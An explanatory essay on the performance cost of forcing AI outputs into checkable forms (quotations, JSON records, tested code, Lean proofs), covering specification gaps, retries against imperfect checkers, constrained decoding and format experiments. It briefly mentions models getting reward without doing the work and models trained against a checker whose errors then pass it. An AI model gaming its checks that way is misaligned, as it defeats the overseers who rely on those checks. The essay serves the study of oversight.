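# The capability tax of forcing AI outputs into cheaply checkable forms

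## Four checkable forms and what is meant by their cost

An overseer can make an AI model's output easier to check by requiring it to take a particular shape. A lawyer may accept only verbatim quotations from a contract, a payments system only a record with fixed fields, a software team only code that passes its tests, and a mathematician only a proof that a computer has checked step by step. Each of these is a checkable form, a required shape of output that lets someone verify some property of the output with far less work than it took to produce. The checker is the program or person that accepts or rejects the output.

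Such a requirement may reduce a model's performance. A model that has to answer in quotations cannot explain anything in its own words, and a model that has to fill in a record may reason worse than it does in ordinary prose. The capability tax of a checkable form is the performance a model loses on a task when its output must take that form, compared with free output. If the tax is high, people will be tempted to drop the requirement and trust the output unchecked. How far anyone can rely on this kind of oversight therefore depends partly on whether the tax rises or falls as models improve.

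### Why ask for a checkable form

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Other work is not easier to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. Reading somebody's code for errors is tedious, but with a good set of test cases anyone can check a new solution quickly.

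A checkable form makes the producer do much of that preparation. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program does what it should, but a mechanical procedure can check whether a given text is a valid proof that it does. The overseer can then reject any program submitted without a valid proof.

The case for requiring checkable outputs has become more pressing as models produce more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power and accumulated knowledge push down the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce expertise keep up the cost of having people verify the result. It predicts that firms will then deploy unverified work, because they are under pressure to automate before anyone can check the results. Ammann gives a similar diagnosis in *Safeguarded AI*, written in May 2026 for ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research: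 AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and the ability to verify it has not kept pace.

The most ambitious response is to demand proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that the developer of a safety-critical system supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The paper objects to testing because testers can miss a serious fault. It argues for formal proofs because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, so people need to understand only those lines, however opaque the system and the proof are.

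Requiring proofs may also make cheating harder. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple notes that it is harder for a model in training to get reward without doing the work when it has to prove correctness for all cases, not just the test cases.

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary research. Most people cannot audit the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem's statement is short. If someone writes both in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step of a formal proof, a human only has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same thing as the informal theorem. Miranda adds that this became more urgent in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, because informal review by experts will not scale to many such arguments.

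### One refund, four answers

Free-prose answers can be wrong even on small matters. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered, wrongly, that a traveller could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, and linked to the airline's policy page, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay $812.02 and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The link made the answer checkable, but the customer still had to do the checking.

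In a simpler, invented example, a customer paid $400 for a course, cancelled 20 days before it began, and wants to know what refund is due. Clause 7 of the contract reads: "A customer who cancels at least 14 days before the start receives 80% of the price, less a $30 handling fee." Customers who cancel later get no refund. A competent model answering in free prose would say $290, show the arithmetic (80% of $400 is $320, minus $30), and mention anything odd about the booking.

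**A quotation.** The model returns clause 7 word for word, and a string match confirms that the words are in the contract. Anthropic's Claude models have a similar feature that, according to its documentation, *Citations*, guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents. The match does not confirm that the clause governs the case. If clause 12 exempts discounted bookings from clause 7, and this customer booked at a discount, the quotation is exact but misleading. The customer also still has to do the arithmetic.

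**A record.** The model fills in a schema, a fixed pattern of named fields and types:

```json
{"clause": 7, "refund_due": 290, "currency": "USD"}
```

A validator confirms that the fields are present and hold the right kinds of value. The provider can guarantee this in advance through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the pattern, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises valid, parseable output on that basis. But the validator would also accept a record with 320 in the refund field, which ignores the handling fee, or one with 4,000. A fixed cap on the field would catch only the 4,000.

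**Code with tests.** The model writes a function that works out any refund under clause 7, and a test suite runs it on chosen inputs:

```python
def refund(price, days):
    if days >= 14:
        return 0.8 * price - 30
    return 0

assert refund(400, 20) == 290
assert refund(400, 13) == 0
```

Both tests pass, which shows that the function gives the expected answer on two inputs. That is more than the validator showed, since somebody had to work out the 290 independently. But no test covers cheap courses. For a $20 course, the function returns 16 minus 30, which would mean the customer owes the school $14 for cancelling.

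**A proof.** The model supplies the function together with a proof, in Lean, that for every non-negative price *p* and every number of days *d*,

refund(*p*, *d*) ≤ *p*.

The kernel accepts the proof, and the result covers infinitely many prices, which no test suite could do. But the $14 charge still satisfies the theorem, because −14 is less than 20, and so would a function that never refunds anything. The theorem protects the school from overpaying, but a different theorem would be needed to protect the customer.

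The translation into Lean can also be wrong. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so a translator who chose that type would prove the theorem about a function that never goes negative, while the Python function could still go negative and charge people. Such a translation would lack faithfulness, which requires the formal version to mean the same as the original.

Amazon's cloud business sells a checker for questions of roughly this kind. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a company uploads a document of rules, and software extracts logical rules and variables from it. Language models then translate each chatbot answer into those variables so that the system can test it against the rules. The chatbot can still answer in ordinary prose. A verdict of "valid" covers only what the variables capture. In the documentation's example,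 a student's claim that a fake doctor's note allows them to hand in homework late may pass if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

### The gap between specification and intent

The refund passes every check and is still wrong because the specification, the exact property that a checker tests, differs from what the user wanted. For programs, this gap can be described with sets. Let *U* be the set of programs that the user would accept and ⟦*s*⟧ the set of programs that satisfy a specification *s*. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) says that a good specification should satisfy ⟦*s*⟧ ⊇ *U*, so that it excludes no program the user would accept, but expects that it will often also allow programs the user would not accept.

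In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid program and complete if it rejects the invalid ones. The refund theorem is sound for clause 7 but very far from complete.

Experts miss such gaps as well. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test showed that an empty list always satisfies it, because it didn't require the result to include the common elements. Changing an "if" to an "if and only if" fixed the specification.

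Lahiri argues more broadly that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may mean keeping one 2 or deleting both, and the list doesn't show which the user wants. Despite the enthusiasm about Lean, Miranda concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

The main objection to the whole approach is that most of what people want has no exact specification. Galois, a formal verification firm, makes this case in *Specifications Don't Exist*. The essay distinguishes what is expensive from what is difficult. Verifying a large existing compiler would be absurdly expensive, but people know what a compiler should do, whereas nobody can say as precisely what a web browser should do.

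Galois spent several years trying to formally specify the PDF format and failed, even though PDF has a maintained standard and countless implementations. PDF readers try to repair faulty documents, each in its own way, and most files in a large collection are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The resulting specification matched neither the behaviour of real readers nor any agreed idea of correct behaviour. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Galois expects engineers to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck.

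Proposals for guaranteed safety face a harder version of the same difficulty, because their specifications refer to the physical and social world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that makers of self-driving cars already use formal verification and still cannot guarantee that a car will not crash. The proofs concern simplified models of the road. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that the problem has only moved, because somebody must now show that the world model matches the world.

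Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They call "harm" a vague predicate and warn that a measurable stand-in may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. They reply in part that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They point to narrow properties that people can state exactly, such as that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials. When a program is translated from C to Rust, the old program supplies much of the specification. They also expect AI to help write specifications, for example by producing cases on which two candidate specifications differ.

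Some early evidence supports that last hope. Lahiri reports on TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so it is weak evidence about browsers. Still, it suggests that people can often recognise what they want in a concrete case when they could not have written down the rule.

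The objection seems right about complete specifications but much weaker against partial ones. Galois itself treats a test case as a limited specification that is immediately useful. Clause 7 is already nearly a formula, but a clause allowing a full refund "in cases of genuine hardship" would not be. Much of what people ask of AI (advice, explanation, a synthesis of many sources) looks more like the hardship clause.

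### Three losses, two other costs

When a requirement of form makes an answer worse, it can do so in three ways that are easy to run together.

- Expressiveness: the right answer has no place in the form. If the school may decide hardship cases at its discretion, a record with a single number for the refund cannot hold the answer "it depends on the school".
- Usefulness: the answer fits and is correct, but serves the reader less well. The customer who gets clause 7 and has to work out the $290 alone has lost something of this kind.
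- Reasoning: the model gets wrong, in the required form, a question that it would have got right in free prose. It might put 320 in the refund field because the format left it no room to work through the fee.

Checkable forms can also require a lot of computation and human effort, even when the answer is just as good. The computation goes into repeated attempts, a second pass that reformats an answer, or a long search for a proof. People have to write the schema, tests or theorem and confirm that it means the right thing. For large verified systems, the proofs have taken far more labour than the code. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools meant to reduce the manual work of improving a policy, and acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

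Using more resources can reduce the loss in capability. Decoupling, for example, uses extra computation to avoid a loss in reasoning by letting the model reason freely first and then putting the result into the required form.

The definition of the tax generalises one from Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, who subtract a model's performance under a required format from its performance in free form:

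capability tax = performance in free form − performance in the required form.

The comparison must use the same model, tasks and grading standard with and without the required form. The difference is positive if the form makes performance worse and negative if it makes it better. Lee and colleagues studied formats such as JSON and LaTeX, which in principle change only the presentation, so any difference counts as damage. Quotations and proofs also change what an answer can contain, so for those forms the difference includes lost expressiveness and, if the graders look for it, lost usefulness.

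Suppose a model answers 100 refund questions and gets 84 right in free prose but 78 in the schema, so the tax is 6 percentage points. This is a net figure, which could come from 9 answers going from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. Suppose also that 2 of the 9 are hardship cases that no number can answer, and the other 7 are slips in reasoning. If the model now answers in prose first and then fills in the record, and this undoes every change except the 2 hardship cases, it scores 82. The tax falls to 2 points, all from lost expressiveness, but the model needs a second pass. A stronger model might score 95 in prose and 96 in the schema, a tax of −1. That wouldn't show that greater capability removes the tax, because these 100 questions may have become too easy for that model to show one.

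Grading matters as much as the subtraction. Someone has to judge the answers against the customer's question, because the validator would pass all 100 records. Someone also has to decide how to score malformed output. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer even when a record would not parse, because they wanted to measure reasoning separately from compliance with the format. A payments system would reject the same record, so its owner would experience a larger tax.

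The evidence on these costs comes in several kinds that are not interchangeable. Theory can show what the costs must be under stated assumptions, but not whether real models meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments put the same questions to the same model with and without a required form. They come closest to isolating the effect of the form, but mostly on questions with short known answers. Benchmarks that pair a mathematical problem in prose with its version in Lean cover harder material, but the two versions may differ in how much similar text the model saw in training and in how strictly graders mark them. Training experiments show what happens when developers reward a model for being checkable, which prompting alone cannot show. Measuring usefulness mostly requires asking readers, whose ratings depend on who they are and what they needed. The best test of the gap between specification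 and intent is to have experts examine work that has already passed its checker. Records of large proof projects give actual hours and lines of code, but they seldom include a second team that did the same job without the proof, and they come from the kinds of system that people already knew how to specify.

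## Theory: what a restriction on form must cost, and what checking gives back

A required form can only take options away. Let *Y* be the set of all outputs that a model could give to a question, let *F* be the subset that fits the form, and let *u*(*y*) be the value of an output *y* to the person who asked. Then

max of *u*(*y*) over *F* ≤ max of *u*(*y*) over *Y*,

because the best output in *F* is also in *Y*. If some best answer already fits the form, the two sides are equal and the form need cost nothing: a refund of $290 goes into a number field without loss. If none does, as when the refund depends on the school's discretion, no amount of skill on the model's part will close the gap.

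But the inequality compares the best possible outputs, while a model's measured score is an average over the outputs it produces. A restriction can raise that average by ruling out mistakes. If a model sometimes answers a yes-or-no question with an evasive essay, allowing only "yes" or "no" will probably improve its score. A checkable form can also raise the score by letting the system discard answers that fail the check and try again.

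### Trying again until the checker accepts

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time in free prose, but only 30% of the time in a form that a checker can test. On a single attempt the capability tax is 40 percentage points. Now let the model try again whenever the checker rejects its answer. If the attempts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, eight attempts succeed with probability

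1 − (1 − 0.3)⁸ = 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94.

With four attempts, the success rate is 76%, which is higher than the free answer's. A system that stops at the first accepted answer or after eight attempts makes about three attempts on average. Measured this way, the tax is −24 points.

Extra attempts alone would not produce this gain. Eight free answers would include a correct one more than 99.9% of the time, but nobody could tell which one. Voting can partly substitute for checking. If nine independent attempts at a yes-or-no question are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A fair comparison would give both sides the same amount of computation, and voting would then shrink the checkable form's advantage. But Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, note that the gains from voting level off quickly and that the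 method is hard to apply to answers that are not short and discrete, such as essays.

The figure of 94% depends heavily on independence. A question that defeats a model once is likely to defeat it again. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general inequality. If the chance of success *p* varies from question to question, or with anything else that repeated attempts share, then with a perfect checker

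pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[*p*])ᵏ,

where E is the average over that variation. Suppose the 30% average comes from two kinds of question in equal number, one that the model gets right 60% of the time and one that it never gets right. Eight attempts then solve nearly all of the first kind and none of the second, for a total of 50%. That is well below the 70% of a single free answer, and further attempts will not help.

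When difficulty varies widely but less extremely, more attempts keep helping, though slowly. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the share of unsolved questions can then fall roughly as *n*^(−α), where *n* is the number of attempts, rather than exponentially. Halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. If α = ½, that is four times as many, so a system that has made 8 attempts needs 32 in total to halve its share of unsolved questions and 128 to halve it again.

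Using a second copy of the model gives little protection. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two AI agents built on the same model both failed a task. One failed 39.4% of the time and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. These agents worked in series, so one agent's failure may have caused the other's, but failures were also correlated between agents working in parallel on models from different vendors.

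### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Real checkers also let errors through. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*. If the model is right with probability *p* on each attempt, an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*, and accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the system then hands over one of the accepted answers at random, *N* independent attempts give a correct result with probability

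(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more attempts don't change it. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches one as the number of attempts grows. If the checker in the example accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, then *a* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.37. Eight attempts give a 79% success rate, and more attempts can't raise it above 81%.

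The loss is smaller with fewer attempts. Compared with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, the loss is at most *N* × *f*, so if the checker accepts only one wrong answer in a thousand, the loss over eight attempts is less than one percentage point. The table compares the cases.

| Situation | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free answer | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| One checkable answer, perfect checker | 30.0% | 0% | 70.0% |
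| Eight independent attempts, perfect checker | 94.2% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Eight attempts, half the questions out of reach | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Eight independent attempts, checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | 79.1% | 18.4% | 2.5% |
| Eight attempts, with both problems | 46.9% | 31.6% | 21.5% |

In the last row, the system returns wrong answers slightly more often than the free-prose model, and each of its wrong answers has passed a check.

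Whether a system should give no answer rather than risk a wrong one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming tasks, using the ordinary test suites of two benchmarks as the checker and much larger hidden suites to find out which accepted programs were correct. When a correct program earned one point and a faulty program that passed the checker lost four, the best policy for all four models they plotted was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computation was free. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be faulty.

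The weaker models in that study also produced more false passes, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they made. The study covered only models from 2024 and earlier, but the formula shows a similar advantage for stronger models. With *f* fixed at 10%, only 34% of accepted answers are correct for a model that is right 5% of the time, against 99% for one that is right 90% of the time. With the same imperfect checker, a stronger model's accepted answers are therefore more likely to be correct, unless its remaining errors are also more likely to pass. That could happen if developers train the model against the checker.

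Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as an oracle, one that never accepts a wrong proof. Unit tests are less thorough, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that they can reject correct programs as well as accept faulty ones. Retries are therefore better suited to formal proof. But for the user, a valid proof of the wrong theorem is also a false acceptance, and retries will not remove this kind of false acceptance either.

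### Constrained decoding and the distortion it causes

A schema validator is a checker too, so a system could simply generate records until one passed. This procedure is called rejection sampling. It leaves the model's relative preferences among valid outputs intact, but with a strict format and a long output nearly every attempt may fail. Constrained decoding avoids the waste by never letting the output become invalid. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step:

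1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. A parser finds the tokens after which some valid completion would still exist.
3. The decoder sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, draws a token and starts again.

Write *x* for the text so far, *t* for a candidate next token and *P*(*t* | *x*) for the model's own probability. Let *m*(*xt*) be 1 if some valid output begins with *xt*, and 0 otherwise. Masking draws the next token from

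*M*(*t* | *x*) = *P*(*t* | *x*) *m*(*xt*) ÷ Σ *P*(*t′* | *x*) *m*(*xt′*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *t′*. Every output is valid, but the valid outputs no longer appear in the proportions that the model gave them. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define the target that masking misses. It is the model's own distribution over whole outputs *w*, conditional on validity:

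*Q*(*w*) = *P*(*w*) ÷ (total probability of all valid outputs) if *w* is valid, and 0 otherwise.

To draw from *Q* one token at a time, the decoder needs to know how likely the model is to end up with a valid output if it carries on freely from *xt*. Park and colleagues call this probability the expected future grammaticality, *c*(*xt*). The correct rule is

*Q*(*t* | *x*) = *P*(*t* | *x*) *c*(*xt*) ÷ Σ *P*(*t′* | *x*) *c*(*xt′*).

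Masking has the same form, except that it replaces *c* with 1 wherever *c* is above zero, so it treats a token that almost always leads to a dead end the same as one that almost never does.

Suppose that the model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Left to itself after A, the model would produce a valid output only 1% of the time; after B, 90% of the time. Masking allows both tokens and therefore picks A 90% of the time. The true conditional probability of A is

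(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.009 ÷ 0.099 ≈ 9%.

So in most runs, masking commits the model to an opening that it would hardly ever have continued with valid text, then forces it into one of the few continuations the grammar allows. Rejection sampling would produce valid outputs in the right proportions, but it would need about ten attempts for each one.

Park and colleagues show the effect on a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and without constraints it produced one about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The first digit was 0 about half the time, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same grammar for a model that assigns every string equal probability.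 Each of the 17 valid strings should appear one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

The exact correction generally can't be computed, because *c* depends on everything the neural network might write next. Park and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability led to invalid text and lowers its estimates of *c* accordingly. Over many samples, the output distribution converges to *Q*. However, the first sample is no better than with masking, and according to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the method slows down badly when text can be invalid in many different ways, because it has to encounter each one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) also approximates *Q*, but uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that start from one sample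 and improve it through repeated random changes.

Even a perfect correction would only restore the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs, which may favour a wrong answer. It also would not undo any harm the instruction to use a format does before the decoder intervenes. Lee and colleagues trace most of the loss they measured to that instruction.

### What a model cannot compute without room to write

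A strict format can also stop a model from working out the answer. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps per token. It gets more steps by writing intermediate results and reading them back, but a grammar that allows only the final answer prevents this.

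Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *CRANE*. If a grammar allows only finitely many outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the model has a bounded number of steps however long the question is. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, it can then solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, in which the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length and each gate turns on when enough of its inputs are on.

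Deciding from a list of one-way streets whether a driver can get from *s* to *t* is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. It is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a machine able to guess can solve with very little memory, and most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for maps of every size when it may write only "yes" or "no".

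Intermediate steps remove the obstacle. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that for any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, some transformer can simulate *t* of the machine's steps by writing *t* tokens. Banerjee and colleagues show that this remains possible under constrained decoding if *RG* replaces the original grammar *G*, where *R* allows a stretch of reasoning and *G* governs the answer that follows. The transformer can then list the places it has reached so far before giving its final "yes" or "no" in the required form.

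The theorem concerns what is possible for inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't predict how many points a particular model will lose on a particular benchmark. It shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will find it. Banerjee and colleagues leave open what happens when the grammar allows infinitely many outputs, as many practical schemas do because they contain a text field of any length. The model can use that field to work out its answer only if the field comes before the answer.

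Greater capability does not remove the limit, because it holds for any fixed number of layers. A deeper network might handle larger maps before it fails, so the restriction may do less harm on everyday questions while still applying to harder ones.

Banerjee and colleagues used this theory to build a decoding method, also called CRANE, that lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, enforces the grammar until a closing marker, and then lets the model write freely again. They tested it on nine open models with GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematical word problems whose answers are formulas. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, constrained output without reasoning and free reasoning both scored 29%, while CRANE scored 38%. With the larger QwQ-32B, constrained output scored 38%, free reasoning 43% and CRANE 46%. Free reasoning lost some of its advantage because some formulas would not parse.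 These made up 18% of the outputs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Their results also help separate the effect of the grammar from the effect of leaving out reasoning. In eight of the nine models, constrained output scored at least as well as free output without reasoning, so for these short formulas the loss came almost entirely from the missing reasoning. A test on translating English into formal logic supports this interpretation. The grammar there already allowed reasoning inside comments, and constrained output matched or beat free reasoning on all three models (39% against 32% for Llama-3.1-8B), though CRANE still did best.

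### Claims with short certificates, and claims without

A model with room to reason may find the right answer but have no quick way to show that it is right. Complexity theory describes when such a way exists. For example, to show that the logical formula "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*)" can be satisfied, a model need only give values that satisfy it, such as *x* and *z* both true. Anyone can then check this certificate by substituting the values. The class NP consists of the problems whose "yes" answers all have short certificates that can be verified quickly. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares such a certificate to a proof in a book, which a reader can check without asking the author anything.

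The opposite claim, that no assignment satisfies a given formula, is much harder to certify. With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ assignments to rule out. A proof can often avoid checking them one by one, but no known method gives a short proof for every such formula, and most theorists believe none exists.

Practical forms have the same asymmetry. A quotation can show that a contract contains a clause, but not that nothing else in the contract overrides it. Passing tests don't rule out a fault in a program, though a single failed test is enough to establish one. A formal proof can establish a claim about all cases, if someone finds a proof of manageable length. So a required form reduces a model's capability least when the claim is that something exists and the model can produce it.

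### Proof by questioning

Some claims with no known short certificate can be checked if the verifier can ask questions. Suppose a seller tells a colour-blind buyer that two otherwise identical pens differ in colour. The buyer hides the pens, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the pens differ, the seller can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the seller can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the buyer. A standard protocol uses the same idea to show that no relabelling of nodes would make two networks identical, a claim for which nobody knows a short certificate in general.

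An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a false one except with small probability. The central theorem, cited in *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, is Shamir's 1992 result that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These include showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment. If there are two provers who cannot talk to each other, the verifier can compare their answers, which lets it check exponentially long computations in polynomial time, according to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023).

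Under these theorems, checking takes little computation, but proving may take an enormous amount because the prover is allowed unlimited computing power. More practical protocols also limit the prover's work, though only for narrower classes of computation. *iSMC* (2026) applies the idea to model checking, in which a program examines the possible states of a design for violations of its specification. Soundness also assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a human reviewer may not. The earlier calculation about retries also applies to a reviewer who overlooks one error in ten.

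*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies interactive proofs to trained models. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct. If the program accepts any wrong answer with probability at most *s*, and accepts the model's answers on a share β of questions, the model must be right on at least a share β − *s* of questions. The verifier also protects the user on each individual question, which an average score cannot do. A model with 90% accuracy may be wrong on a particular question, but a sound verifier will probably reject the answer if it is.

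Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The claim that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 implies that no larger common divisor exists. A verifier can confirm this without a search. Since 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6. The multipliers 3 and −2 are therefore a short certificate, once the verifier has checked that 6 divides both numbers.

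A small transformer trained only to give the greatest common divisor of two numbers was right 99.8% of the time. When trained to also give the multipliers that prove the answer, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved its answer on only 60.3% of questions. Amit and colleagues then added the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which produces the multipliers, to the training, and the model proved its answer on 96.0% of questions. If unproved answers count as failures, adding these steps cut the capability tax from 39.5 percentage points to 3.8. The experiment used numbers up to 10,000 and a problem with a known, simple certificate. Each new task would need its own verifier and, with their current method, its own trained model.

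### Reason first, translate afterwards

All this supports decoupling. While the model is reasoning, no form constrains it, so it makes the same mistakes as it would have made in free prose. A correct answer can go wrong afterwards only if the form has no place for it or the translation garbles it. Hence

capability tax ≤ P(right in prose, but the form cannot hold the answer) + P(right in prose and the form can hold it, but the translation is wrong).

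The tax may be lower than this bound because the translation step occasionally corrects a wrong answer. In the earlier example of 100 refund questions, decoupling cut the tax from 6 points to 2, and the remaining 2 points came from the hardship cases that no number can answer. If the translator also garbled one answer, the tax would be 3 points. Lee and colleagues found a recovery of this kind in most of their tests with schemas.

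How much decoupling saves depends on how hard the translation is. Copying $290 into a field is trivial, while turning a clear description of an algorithm into code takes more care. A proof in Lean can be harder to write than the prose argument behind it, because mathematicians leave out steps that Lean's kernel requires, and filling them in may be most of the work. With quotations, the usual difficulty is that no translation exists. For example, if an answer follows from two clauses together, no passage in the contract states it.

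Besides requiring extra computation, decoupling gives up any benefit that the form brings to the reasoning, as when a template makes a model work through a puzzle more carefully. The checker also examines only the translated result. That is enough for a proof, which can be verified without knowing how it was found, but a record containing the number 290 is no better checked than before, even if the unseen reasoning was careful.

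The bound also suggests that the part of the tax due to translation errors should shrink as models improve, because those errors should become rarer. The part due to the form's limits can grow. Suppose 10 of the 100 refund questions are hardship cases. A weak model that answers 2 of them correctly in prose loses 2 points when it has to give a number, while a strong model that answers 9 correctly loses 9. The school could recover those points by adding a text field for conditions, but its validator could not check whether that text was true.

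## Controlled experiments: the same questions with and without a schema

The refund record in the earlier example was JSON, a common format for passing a model's answer to other software. In 2024, researchers and software makers began arguing publicly about whether asking for JSON makes the answer worse.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on the same questions under four levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the model answered in ordinary language. At the second, it answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer into the required format. At the third, the prompt told it to use JSON, XML or YAML. At the strictest, it ran in "JSON mode", a provider setting meant to make the output valid JSON. The schemas had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, and the team averaged the results over nine variations of each prompt.

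On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, an instruction to follow a JSON schema lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 76% to 49%, Llama-3-8B's from 75% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 87% to 23%. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. When the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude recovered almost all of their lost accuracy, and Llama recovered to 65%.

Part of the drop came from the output format rather than from poor reasoning. About 60% of Claude's JSON answers on GSM8K would not parse, which is nearly as large as its whole drop. On a task that asks for the last letters of several names joined together, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode wrote the answer field before the reasoning field every time, so it had to answer before working anything out. But Llama-3-8B lost 38 points on the same task even though almost all of its answers parsed.

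On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode markedly raised Gemini's score when the models had to pick a patient's illness from a list of 49, and it did about as well as free text or better on the other tasks. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers.

The rebuttal came from .txt, which develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B and objected mainly that the prompts had been unequal. The free-text prompt included instructions for formatting the answer, but the only formatting instruction in a JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task was that the model "must use the tool", with no mention of JSON, the fields or any particular tool.

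Kurt also objected to the original study's use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers from free-text responses. On one set of recorded outputs, Llama scored 35% with a strict pattern match, 57% with Claude's extraction, and 61% with a handful of looser patterns. The extraction method alone therefore changed the free-text score by up to 26 points.

With better prompts, enforcing the format raised the score from 73% to 77% on last letters, from 77% to 78% on GSM8K and from 41% to 44% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. These gains are small. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a four-point gain is six questions, and Kurt's schema accepted only answers of four capital letters, which by itself rules out some mistakes. Both sides of the last-letter comparison also asked for JSON, so it measured the effect of enforcing the format but not the effect of asking for it.

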